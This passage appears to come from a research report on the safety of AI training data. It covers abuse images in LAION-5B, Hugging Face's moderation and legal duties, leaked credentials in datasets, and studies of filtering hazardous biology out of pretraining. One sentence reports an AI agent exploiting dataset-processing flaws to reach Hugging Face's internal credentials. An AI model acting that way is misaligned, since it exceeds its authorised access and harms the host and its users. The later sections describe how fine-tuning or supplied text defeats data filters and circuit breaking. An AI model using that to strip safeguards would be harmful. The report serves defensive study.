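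Stability AI responded that another company, Runway, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, and that its own models were trained on a filtered part of the dataset. Google said it had used only LAION-400M, an older and smaller dataset, and only for a first research version of its Imagen generator that it never released. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) lists Imagen among the models trained on parts of LAION-5B. Google's account is more specific and agrees with Thiel's report, so it is probably correct.

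None of these replies addressed the models already in circulation. Thiel estimated that people had built thousands of models from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and recommended that platforms stop distributing those without safeguards. Runway removed the original model from Hugging Face in the same week that LAION released the cleaned dataset, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The most popular of the affected models therefore stayed available for eight months after the dataset was taken down.

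It is also unclear how much the illegal images changed what the models could do. Thiel found that a model can produce abuse images by combining what it learned separately about children and about sexual activity, though the real images probably had some influence. Removing 2,236 links protects the victims from further copying of their images, but it may do little to change what a model can produce. Thiel suggested that compilers might have to leave out whole categories, such as all explicit images or all images of children.

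The audit may also have made labs more secretive. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) observes that Stability AI named LAION as a source for early versions of Stable Diffusion, but described the training data of a 2024 model only as "a wide variety of data", including synthetic and filtered public data. The paper suggests that scrutiny of LAION and AI developers may explain the change. Thiel could audit LAION-5B only because LAION had published it, so a lab that keeps its data private avoids both the audit and the bad publicity.

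### The White House commitments of September 2024

Two weeks after the repair, the White House (2024) announced voluntary commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which includes both abuse images of children and intimate images of adults shared without their consent. There were three pledges:

| Pledge | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Source datasets responsibly and safeguard them from image-based sexual abuse | Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Common Crawl, Microsoft, OpenAI |
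| Stress-test models during development, to guard against their producing such images | Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Remove nude images from training data, "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model" | Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI |

It makes sense that Common Crawl did not join the second pledge, because it has no models to test. A data supplier could have made the third pledge, but it conflicts with Common Crawl's policy of leaving content filtering to its users.

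The first pledge is also in some tension with that policy, because Common Crawl promised to safeguard its data against one kind of content. This was an important concession in principle, since Common Crawl accepted that the party at the start of the chain has some responsibility. But the announcement included no deadline or method, and it assigned nobody to check. LAION, Stability AI and Runway were not among the signatories, and no pledge covered biology or computer security.

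### Labs' own scans, and British law on testing

Large labs now search their own training data for abuse images, with widely varying results. In 2025 NCMEC received 1.5 million reports related to generative AI, including 1.1 million from Amazon's AI services. Other companies sent just over 12,000 reports of abuse images found in training data.

The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg investigation, only partly explains the difference. Amazon compared its training data with hashes of known images and removed the matches before training. It deliberately set a loose threshold, which it says produced a high percentage of false positives, so the 1.1 million reports are not a count of abuse images. Google and OpenAI also said they had found and reported suspected material. Meta and Anthropic said they search for it, and Anthropic said it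 had found nothing to report.

Amazon did not include the images' origins in its reports, saying it had obtained the data from outside sources and did not have those details. An NCMEC official called the reports "inactionable" because investigators could neither trace the images nor get them taken down. LAION, by contrast, had listed a web address for every image, which allowed Stanford to report them to NCMEC and C3P. If this information is lost as a dataset passes from one party to the next, a lab can still protect its own model but can't help remove the images at their source.

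The law can also stop labs from checking their models. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025), a British minister, explained that the law blocked companies from testing whether an AI model could produce abuse images, or put them at serious legal risk if they tried, because a successful test creates an illegal image. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law in April 2026, lets the government make regulations that give authorised testers a defence.

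The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to possess models built to generate abuse images, though the offence was not yet in force in August 2026. The government's factsheet on the Act says the defence may also allow approved organisations to possess these models. The minister described the defence as a way to test what models can do, so it may not cover someone who searches a training dataset, as Thiel did.

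### Would the same audit work for biology or computer security?

The law defines abuse images, so Thiel's team did not have to decide what to look for. C3P's staff could usually settle a doubtful case by looking at the image, although they could not always tell a person's age. Even specialists might disagree about whether the virology paper or a hacking tutorial is hazardous.

Nobody argued for keeping the confirmed images, because possessing them is a crime. Getting hazardous text removed would be harder, since a compiler who removed the virology paper would be deleting a lawful publication and could expect objections. The criminal law also hindered the search for abuse images. Thiel said that evidence had stayed anecdotal partly because people were not allowed to look for it. An audit for hazardous text would be easier to carry out than Thiel's, because biologists can legally read the papers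 in an open corpus and security researchers can read the tutorials.

The audit also depended on organisations that had spent years cataloguing images and had permission to handle them. Biology and computer security have partial equivalents. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests against lists of dangerous sequences, and security firms share hashes of known malicious programs. But these lists cover only genetic sequences and software, and language models are also trained on papers, manuals and forum posts. FineWeb's compilers had no organisation like C3P to send a suspect laboratory protocol to.

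Even with such an organisation, hash matching would work less well on text. Finding copies of known abuse images is useful in itself because each copy harms the person in it. With a laboratory method, the information is the danger, and a review article or a student's thesis can repeat it in different words. A hash would find the original paper but miss both of those. To find them, an auditor would need a classifier that recognises the subject, which would sometimes flag harmless work.

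The organisation would also have to restrict access to its hash list. The papers are public, so anyone with the list could hash a whole archive and see which papers were on it.

Of these conditions, openness carries over best to text corpora. Anyone can download FineWeb, DCLM and the Common Pile, and they contain the text itself, so an auditor would not lose a third of the evidence to dead links. The auditor would not need anyone's permission, just as Microsoft did not for its audit of toxic pages.

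## Hugging Face and the duties of a host

Anyone auditing the open text corpora would find most of them on Hugging Face. The company began in New York in 2016 as a chatbot company and now runs the largest site for sharing AI models and datasets. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, reported that the site had more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 18 million users.

Hugging Face also compiles its own datasets, including FineWeb and FineWeb2. Since April 2026 it has held copies of part of Common Crawl's archive, in what Common Crawl describes as an experiment covering the April, May and June crawls. Users can search the index of web addresses and read the files they want without downloading a whole crawl, which makes the archive easier to train on and to audit.

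The chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a US Justice Department inquiry into whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals. On 4 December the deal needed regulators' approval, and Nvidia still aimed to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

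Nvidia is already the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 250 datasets. The purchase would make one company a dataset compiler, a host and an AI lab, and Hugging Face's moderators would have to judge their parent company's uploads. Huang promises that the platform will stay open to every model builder and says Nvidia could help improve safety, among other things, but he does not commit to screening datasets.

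### What the content policy covers

*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) traces how Hugging Face acquired a content policy after opening its site to uploads without one. The company's first terms of service, from May 2021, covered content only briefly but let it remove anything it was concerned about. In 2022 a YouTuber uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on more than 130 million posts from a forum notorious for far-right hate. Hugging Face's staff discussed the model in public, considered leaving it up with warnings, and then blocked it.

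A policy followed that August, but it set clear rules only for comments and discussions. In June 2023 the company replaced it with a single list of restrictions for everything on the site, including datasets. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) names consent as the core value, meaning people's consent to what they see and to how others represent them. Consent is a good basis for rules on intimate images and personal data, but it is little help with the virology paper, whose authors are happy for anyone to read it.

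The August 2023 version came closest to covering hazardous content. It restricted anything that "promotes high-risk activities", such as weapons development, gambling and plagiarism. It also restricted malware and code designed to break into computers.

ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, has published extracts from the policy as it stood in May 2026. Its *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* quotes the rules on abuse, terrorist content, privacy and intellectual property. Its *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes the rule against content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them.

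Hugging Face's rules closest to biology and computer security depend on what the content promotes or what its author designed it to do. The virology paper passes because it promotes nothing and was written for other scientists, and a tutorial on ethical hacking passes for the same reason. The rules cover illegal and abusive content, malicious code and the promotion of weapons, but not knowledge that is hazardous regardless of its author's intent.

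ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* notes that Hugging Face reserves the right to moderate further kinds of content as machine learning advances. The company could still use this clause to remove a collection of dangerous laboratory methods, but the clause does not oblige it to look for one.

One provision does depend on what content could be used for. Before uploading anything, users must take steps to minimise the risk that it "could be used to generate" child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas labels this a rule for Australian users. A similar rule for biological weapons would, in principle, cover the virology paper. It would also make the uploader responsible for minimising the risk. The uploader usually knows more about a dataset than the host does, but hasn't read every page of a corpus with billions of them either.

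Gorwa and Veale explain why platforms prefer to judge models by intent. A platform can assess a model by its intended use, by misuse that has already happened, or by what people could do with it. The intended use is often clear from the description, whereas the other two require staff who can monitor misuse or foresee it. The same is true of datasets. Even rules about intent are hard to enforce. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published in the newsletter Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that models marketed for cyberattacks remained on the site despite its policy.

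### Reports, removals and automatic scans

Users can report a problem with a dataset from the dataset's page. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the user chooses a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and writes a description. The site then opens a public discussion. Hugging Face can remove the content, disable access to it, or suspend the uploader's account. An uploader who disagrees can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute body.

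Copyright owners have a more formal procedure. They send a takedown notice, and the uploader can answer with a counter-notice. If the counter-notice meets the legal requirements, the owner has 14 US business days to take legal action. Hugging Face publishes the takedown notices it receives.

This openness works well for arguments about copyright or bias, but a public report of hazardous content, like a public hazard label, would lead attackers to the material. The reporter would do better to write to the company privately.

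As with LAION-5B, removal does not delete copies people have already downloaded. Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses*, give the example of WizardLM 2, a model that Microsoft released on Hugging Face and quickly deleted because the company had skipped a toxicity test. Users had already downloaded and reshared it, and Microsoft could not withdraw the open licence. Nor can a publisher recall copies of a dataset or withdraw its licence once it has been released openly and downloaded.

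Hugging Face also automatically scans uploads for malware and for a type of model file that can execute hidden code when someone opens it. Since 2024 it has searched new uploads for working passwords and keys, and it emails the uploader when it finds one. These scans are designed to protect people's computers and accounts, so they don't flag hazardous text such as a dangerous laboratory protocol.

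### Gating the WMDP biology corpus

An uploader can also gate a dataset, requiring visitors to log in, share their username and email address, and accept the uploader's conditions before downloading it. Hugging Face supplies the form, and the uploader decides whether to admit everyone who completes it or approve each request individually.

One gated dataset accompanies WMDP, the multiple-choice test of proxy knowledge. Li and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to practise removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model, which requires examples of text containing that knowledge. For biology, they collected the scientific papers behind the test's questions and released them only to registered users. They published a matching set of ordinary biology papers openly.

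The gate mainly protects the selection of papers, since most of the gated papers are available elsewhere. Specialists chose these papers for their closeness to dangerous knowledge, and an attacker without access to the selection would have to do that work alone.

The gate also makes the collection unlikely to end up in the next web crawl by accident, because a crawler can't log in and accept conditions. It also gives the uploader a record of who requested access. But a requester can give a false name, and an approved user can post the files somewhere else.

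Gating works here because specialists have already separated a small set of papers from the rest of biology. In FineWeb, any hazardous pages are scattered among billions of harmless ones, so a gate would inconvenience every user to restrict access to a tiny part of the data. With a gate, the compilers would at least learn who had downloaded the corpus, which they rarely know otherwise.

### Truffle Security's search for working keys

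An outside firm, Truffle Security, ran the largest search of Hugging Face's datasets. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes how the firm used TruffleHog, its program for finding passwords and keys left in files by mistake, to scan all 187 million files in the site's public datasets. The scan found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, spread over 6,003 datasets, or a little over 1% of the datasets on the site by Huang's total.

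A credential is a password, key or token that gives its holder access to an account or computer system. Unlike a hacking tutorial, a working credential lets a reader in immediately, without skill or an AI model. Anyone can download the dataset and search it for credentials.

The most serious credential that Ayrey describes gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data on an estimated 3.7% of the world's population. Others gave access to 3,811 Google cloud projects and 8,594 databases. The firm also found 223 tokens that could be used to change code on GitHub, where programmers store and share software. Some belonged to accounts connected to programs that millions of people install, so an attacker could have added malicious code to an update.

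Another 237 credentials allowed changes to content on Hugging Face itself. An attacker could use a credential found in one dataset to alter another, and labs might then train on the altered version.

Many of the remaining keys give access to very little data. Half of the databases of one common type held less than 2.8 megabytes, and their names suggest tutorials and test projects. Truffle Security checked that each credential worked but looked only at information such as how much data it gave access to. The count is therefore reliable, but the total damage an attacker could do is uncertain. The firm also sells tools for this problem, so it has a reason to emphasise the worst cases.

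In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had exploited flaws in how the company processes datasets and reached internal credentials, according to Free Press Journal's *Explained* (2026).

Most of these keys probably got into the datasets by accident. In one case, someone pasted code containing a Brazilian lending company's Amazon cloud key into a chatbot. The conversation became part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of a million chats, and other users copied it about 18 times. Hugging Face's upload scan is poorly suited to a case like this because it warns the uploader, who does not own the key and cannot cancel it.

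### Who fixed the leaks

Truffle Security told Hugging Face about the results before publishing them and also disclosed its findings about the most sensitive accounts. Hugging Face's chief technology officer responded by writing code that lets TruffleHog search the site's storage buckets, the kind of storage that holds the Common Crawl copies. Truffle Security has since found many more keys in such buckets.

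Hugging Face can delete a file that contains a leaked access key, but only the key's owner or the service that issued it can cancel the key. Cancelling the key is much more effective than deleting the file because it makes every copy useless at once, including copies on private computers and any that a model has memorised. Nobody can cancel a laboratory method, so any copy that remains after a host deletes the file is still usable.

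Owners have been slow to use this remedy. In August 2026 Truffle Security rechecked 10,616 leaked keys for Amazon's cloud service from Hugging Face datasets and other public places. Its *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* reports that 88% still worked and that the typical working key was five years old. The firm was notifying every owner it could identify.

The following month, Truffle Security published a scan of The Stack v3, a copy of 224 million public GitHub repositories made for training AI models. *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) found that half of the credentials that still worked had been public for more than two years. GitHub now blocks uploads containing keys it recognises, which has roughly halved the rate at which those keys reach public code. But 51.8% of the working credentials were in formats GitHub's block does not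 recognise.

An earlier scan had a better outcome. Truffle Security searched Common Crawl's December 2024 crawl, about 400 terabytes of text from 2.67 billion pages, and found 11,908 working credentials. It contacted the services whose customers were most affected and helped them cancel several thousand keys. A service can cancel many keys at once, so contacting it is faster than tracking down each key's owner.

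Both scans found about 30 working credentials per terabyte. The comparison is loose because Hugging Face also stores code, images and compressed files, but it provides no evidence that working credentials become rarer as datasets pass from the crawler to the host.

The Hugging Face scan also weakens the argument that shared training data is too big to audit, since one firm searched all the public datasets on the largest host. But keys are easier to find than hazardous biology, because many have a recognisable format and a program can test a suspected key by trying to log in.

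### What the law requires of a host

The European Union's Digital Services Act exempts a host from liability for illegal content that its users upload, as long as the host does not know about it. To keep the exemption, a host that learns of such content must promptly remove it or block access to it. The host must give people a way to report illegal content, and a report that makes the illegality clear counts as knowledge. The Act also bars governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store, so Hugging Face does not have to search its datasets for illegal material.

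In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Act bars courts from treating a host as the publisher of material that someone else provided. Courts have held since 1997 that a host keeps this protection even after someone complains. The protection does not apply to federal criminal law or intellectual property law. Separate laws protect hosts that remove pirated material when they receive a notice, and require hosts to report child abuse images they become aware of.

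Suppose a user uploads a collection of openly licensed biology papers that includes the virology paper, and a biosecurity researcher writes to Hugging Face to explain how someone could misuse its method. Under the European Act, the company has to consider whether the paper is illegal. It is legal, because a journal lawfully published it and its licence allows anyone to share it. Hugging Face has to reply to the researcher, but it can leave the paper up without losing its exemption.

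In the United States the letter would have even less effect. If an attacker later used the method and a victim sued Hugging Face for hosting it, Section 230 would probably defeat the claim, although courts have little experience applying it to training data. A federal law makes it a crime to distribute instructions for weapons of mass destruction, but only if the distributor intends them to help with a violent crime or knows that the recipient intends to use them for one. Someone who uploads a large collection of biology papers would rarely meet that condition.

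| Content in a user's dataset | What an EU host must do after a valid notice | What a US host must do |
|---|---|---|
| An image of child sexual abuse | Remove it promptly or lose the exemption | Report it to NCMEC |
| A pirated book | Remove it promptly or lose the exemption | Remove it to keep its protection under copyright law |
| The virology paper | Reply to the notice | Nothing |

British terrorism law comes closer to judging a document by its usefulness to an attacker. Gorwa and Veale point to an offence that covers information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone preparing an act of terrorism. They think a language model that could restate the gist of a terrorist manual would probably meet this test. But reasonable excuse is a defence, and it can include academic research, so the offence is poorly suited to removing journal articles.

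The law allows a host to do more. Section 230 protects a host that removes objectionable material in good faith, and a host doesn't lose its exemption under the European Act merely because it voluntarily searches for illegal content. Gorwa and Veale note that the Act also requires platforms to enforce their own terms proportionately. If Hugging Face adopted a rule on hazardous biology, it would have to apply it with some care and consistency, which would require specialist reviewers.

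Both laws protect a host from liability for what other people upload, but Hugging Face's own staff selected and cleaned the text in FineWeb. The company therefore could not easily defend itself as a mere host if someone brought a claim over the corpus's contents. A claimant would still need to show that including a lawful paper breached some legal duty.

The European Act has stricter rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to public security and public health, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. These duties can extend to lawful content. Gorwa and Veale thought Hugging Face was probably well below the threshold in 2023. It probably still is, since it has 18 million users worldwide, although visitors without accounts can also count toward the threshold.

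## Deep Ignorance: filtering an open corpus for biological threats

None of the compilers described so far reported searching their text for hazardous biology. EleutherAI, the non-profit lab that made Pile-CC, tested whether a compiler could do this effectively, working with the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. O'Brien and colleagues filtered text from DCLM and other open datasets, trained language models on the filtered and unfiltered versions, and compared what the models had learned. They published the experiment in August 2025 and revised the paper in February 2026.

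O'Brien and colleagues called the project Deep Ignorance because they wanted a model that had never learned the dangerous facts. In an account for a general audience, they also complained that labs mentioned filtering their data for safety without describing the method, the amount removed or the effect. They suggested that labs keep such details private to protect their competitive position and avoid copyright lawsuits. EleutherAI publishes its training methods anyway, so it could show the whole process.

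### Building the filter

Building a filter requires examples of what to remove. The team used the 24,453 papers in the gated WMDP biology collection, along with the 66,360 in the matching open collection on general biology.

The first stage of the filter is a blocklist. The team gave 15,231 of the gated papers to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and asked it to extract technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. The model then rechecked each term and kept those relevant to biological risk. Some of these terms were still common in harmless biology, so the team kept a term only if the gated papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences. The final list has 6,178 terms.

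A program searches every document for these terms. A document with fewer than two of them goes straight into the training data, so one stray mention is not enough to flag it. This step cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents. The search is inexpensive to run because it needs only ordinary processors, and many can work on different documents at once.

The second stage is a classifier that can review the documents the blocklist flags. The team trained ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 documents to recognise the targeted knowledge. The gated collection is almost entirely scientific papers, but the same knowledge could appear on the web in a lecture transcript or an exam. The team therefore had another model rewrite papers in those forms, and added web pages that Llama had labelled.

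The classifier scores a long document in chunks, and the filter rejects the whole document if any chunk scores above a cut-off. The team set this cut-off at about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a low score could lead to rejection.

On a test set of papers and web pages, the blocklist flagged 98% of the documents that contained the targeted knowledge. Only 44% of the documents it flagged contained that knowledge, which is why a second stage is useful. The team had drawn the Llama-labelled web pages in the test from those the blocklist had already flagged, so the 98% figure is weak evidence of how many hazardous web pages the blocklist missed.

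### What the strong and weak versions removed

The team's main comparison used two versions of the filter. The strong version skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million of 410 million, and 9.36% of the mid-training documents.

The weak version filters the pretraining text in the same way and also removed 8.42% there. It uses the classifier only on the mid-training data, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. The team replaced these with documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same. Mid-training supplied only 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens, so the two versions differ much less than their names suggest.

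Unlike the filters behind FineWeb or the Common Pile, either version would probably remove the hypothetical virology paper on purpose. Both would also remove a lot of harmless text. The weak version rejected an encyclopaedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid-19, a news story about oil prices that mentioned the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying.

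In its August 2025 announcement of the work, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, the University of Oxford said that the pipeline removed "only the relevant materials". That is clearly wrong. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably have a high rate of false alarms. They did not measure the rate on the real training data, because people would have had to label a very large number of documents.

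Another weakness is that the team trained the classifier only on English text, which it suspects caused some of the false alarms on translation exercises. A compiler of a multilingual corpus, such as FineWeb2, would need new terms and training examples for each language, or hazardous papers in other languages might get through.

### The cost of filtering

Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. O'Brien and colleagues calculate that building the filter and running both stages on all the text added 0.83% to the computation needed to train one model. The weak version added 0.61%, because it used the classifier on much less text.

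These percentages count arithmetic operations, and filtering takes a larger share when measured in chip-hours. It used eighty chips for a day and a half, or about 2,900 chip-hours, which is about 18% of the roughly 15,600 chip-hours it took to train one of the team's models. The share is higher probably because the filtering software used the chips much less efficiently than the training software did. A lab renting chips would care more about the hours, although it could reuse the filtered text for many models.

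Testing a filter costs much more than running it, because researchers must train a model to find out what it fails to learn. A compute contract worth $476,000 covered the team's pretraining runs. The expense helps explain why few groups outside the large labs have done such experiments. Feedback is also slow. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that a mistake in the filter may only become apparent at the end of a long training run.

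### What the filtered models knew

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The team kept the design and training settings the same so that differences between the models would come from the data. Filtering left slightly less text, so the team repeated a little of it to train the filtered models on the same total.

The table gives the results, including those on the two stricter versions of the WMDP biology test.

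| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining documents removed | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Mid-training documents removed | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP biology, without easily guessed questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
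| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the models had to rate each answer separately, both filtered models scored about 25%, the score expected from random guessing. The effect of filtering looked smaller in the multiple-choice version. After the earlier correction for guessing, the unfiltered model could answer about 24% of those questions and the filtered models 12–14%. Either the filtered models kept roughly half of the knowledge, or some of the remaining questions still contain clues.

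The team also checked whether the filtered models had too little practice with multiple-choice biology questions. It trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 100,000 practice documents covering many subjects, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. Both models improved by about two percentage points, so lack of practice does not explain the gap between them.

The general scores hardly changed, even though the team had discarded one document in twelve. This surprised O'Brien and colleagues, who concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. The weak filter's higher average is less important. It comes almost entirely from a seven-point gain on one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Removing virology papers should not help with that, so the gain is probably due to chance.

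But some users would lose more than these averages suggest. Deep Ignorance measured harmless biology knowledge with high-school and college questions, and left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap heavily with WMDP. This is a reasonable way to test whether the filter spares other subjects, but it doesn't show how much worse a filtered model would be for a vaccine researcher, who needs virology.

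The blocklist's terms also come from the papers behind the test's questions, so the filter and the test share a source. The low scores are good evidence that the filter removed what the test covers, but weaker evidence about hazardous knowledge that its writers did not think of or left out as too sensitive.

Finally, the unfiltered model had limited knowledge of biology. The team stopped training it once it passed 50% on the full biology test, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 72.4%. A stronger model may learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which O'Brien co-wrote, lists as open questions whether larger models that learn more from each example need more extensive filtering, and whether a model could develop dangerous capabilities from harmless documents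 that pass a filter.

### Resistance to further training

The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on the gated papers for 10,000 steps, using about 305 million tokens. For comparison, it did the same to unfiltered models that it had protected with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text.

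Circuit breaking failed quickly under fine-tuning. Even ordinary encyclopaedia articles undid it, so a company could remove the safeguard by accident while adapting a model to its own documents. The same articles had no effect on the filtered models. Fine-tuning on the gated papers raised the filtered models' scores, but they still finished noticeably below the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that filtering was more than ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as the best methods applied after pretraining.

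This is an improvement, since most earlier studies had tested safeguards against 3,000 steps or fewer. But O'Brien and colleagues claimed only "tamper-resistance rather than tamper-robustness", meaning that they expected attackers with enough good data to defeat the filter eventually. They hoped that it would be sufficient against attackers with little data.

In a bolder public announcement, the University of Oxford called the work "a major advance". It quoted Stephen Casper, the paper's other lead author, as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The team's own results contradict his claim, because further training did improve the model's scores.

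The cause of the resistance is also disputed. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) tested the released models and argue that the loss of the information that the filter removed may explain little or none of the resistance.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the gated papers with incorrect facts and added the rewritten papers to the mid-training data. This made the models slightly slower to learn the real facts in some tests, but often raised their WMDP scores before any attack. The team suspects that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

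### When the user supplies the information

Filtered models can still use information supplied in the prompt. To test this, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of gated papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

Filtering keeps a model from learning certain facts, but the model can still understand text well enough to use a paper that someone gives it. This limitation matters more as models gain search tools, because they can look up information that was filtered out of their training data.

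Circuit breaking did better here because it interferes with the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. Combining it with filtering therefore protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But fine-tuning weakens circuit breaking, and every combination failed when the team both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues played down this weakness in a footnote. They argued that someone who can search for a paper can also read it, so a model that searches for it would add little. They also pointed out that a lab running a model on its own servers could benefit from the weakness by giving only trusted researchers access to a database of the missing papers. That option does not exist once the weights are public.

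### Removing words instead of documents

A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents has to discard a lot of harmless text to catch a few hazardous sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested removing individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to remove it without damaging the models' knowledge of related biology.

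One of their examples is an article about hydroponic farming that briefly mentions foodborne illness. A document filter must keep or discard the whole article, but a token filter can remove the few medical words and leave the text about farming.

Labelling each token is the hard part. Rathi and Radford began with a tool that separates the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 model into thousands of features, and used a language model to describe what each feature responds to. They selected 600 features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. Running this process on a whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a small classifier to do the filtering.

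The researchers tried two ways of using the classifier's results. In the first, the model still read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the second, a placeholder replaced each medical token, so the model never saw it. The second method removed more medical knowledge but left gaps in sentences.

Replacing the tokens left the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicting medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For removing whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for their use on full-sized models.

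Document filtering resisted fine-tuning less well in Rathi and Radford's experiment than in EleutherAI's. Rathi and Radford compared it with RMU, the method for removing knowledge from a trained model that Li and colleagues published with WMDP. Compared with undoing RMU, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much medical text, while undoing token replacement took 13 times as much. The two experiments used different models, subjects and measures of recovery, so this does not refute the earlier result, but it suggests that the advantage of document filtering depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

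Token filtering also made the models easier to control. Someone who removes dangerous knowledge would still want the model to refuse dangerous questions rather than invent answers. After the same refusal training, models trained with token replacement refused medical questions about twice as often as models trained on unfiltered text, and still answered ordinary questions. Models trained on document-filtered text refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

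Token filtering leaves a placeholder wherever it removes text. If a compiler publishes the filtered corpus, anyone with the original text could use the placeholders to find the removed sentences. The method is easier to use inside a lab, which does not have to publish its training data.

### Training a model against the removed text

After either kind of filtering, a model can still learn about the filtered subject from the remaining text. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds a second step that uses some of the removed documents to train the model in the opposite direction. It also uses medicine as the stand-in subject, with models of up to about one billion parameters.

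The researchers first removed the documents that a classifier rated most medical, which made up 20% of the corpus, and trained the model on the rest. Normal training steps change the weights to make the model better at predicting text, but after every 50 of these, the researchers added one step to make it worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. The model's general predictions hardly got worse, though it lost slightly more biology knowledge than with filtering alone.

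Glarou and Jaggi then measured how much medical text it took to bring each of their largest models up to the unfiltered model's level.

| Method | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens |

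The last method needed more than 20 times as much text as document filtering alone. For the smallest model tested, it needed only three times as much, so the advantage grew with model size.

The absolute amounts are small, however. Papers in the gated WMDP collection average about 6,000 tokens, so 0.10 million tokens is equivalent to about 16 such papers and 2.09 million to about 340. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these amounts are small and say their results may not carry over to larger models or to real hazards.

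Document filtering failed after 0.10 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment but partly held up against 305 million in the EleutherAI experiment, probably mainly because the two studies measured recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it could predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model, and a model can get much of the way there by learning the papers' style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues asked specialist questions, which require particular facts. The second measure is closer to what matters for misuse, so the larger figure is more relevant, although neither measure tests whether a model could help someone in a laboratory.

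Suppression also means that the lab training the model needs the hazardous documents. If a compiler deletes them before publishing a corpus, a lab that downloads it has none to train its model against. The compiler would have to share the deleted documents privately with labs it trusted, or leave both filtering and suppression to the lab.

### What it costs to undo the filter

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated that reversing the EleutherAI filter would cost less than $100. They put the cost of computing time for one of the original fine-tuning runs at about $50. The team includes staff of the UK AI Security Institute, which also took part in the original experiment.

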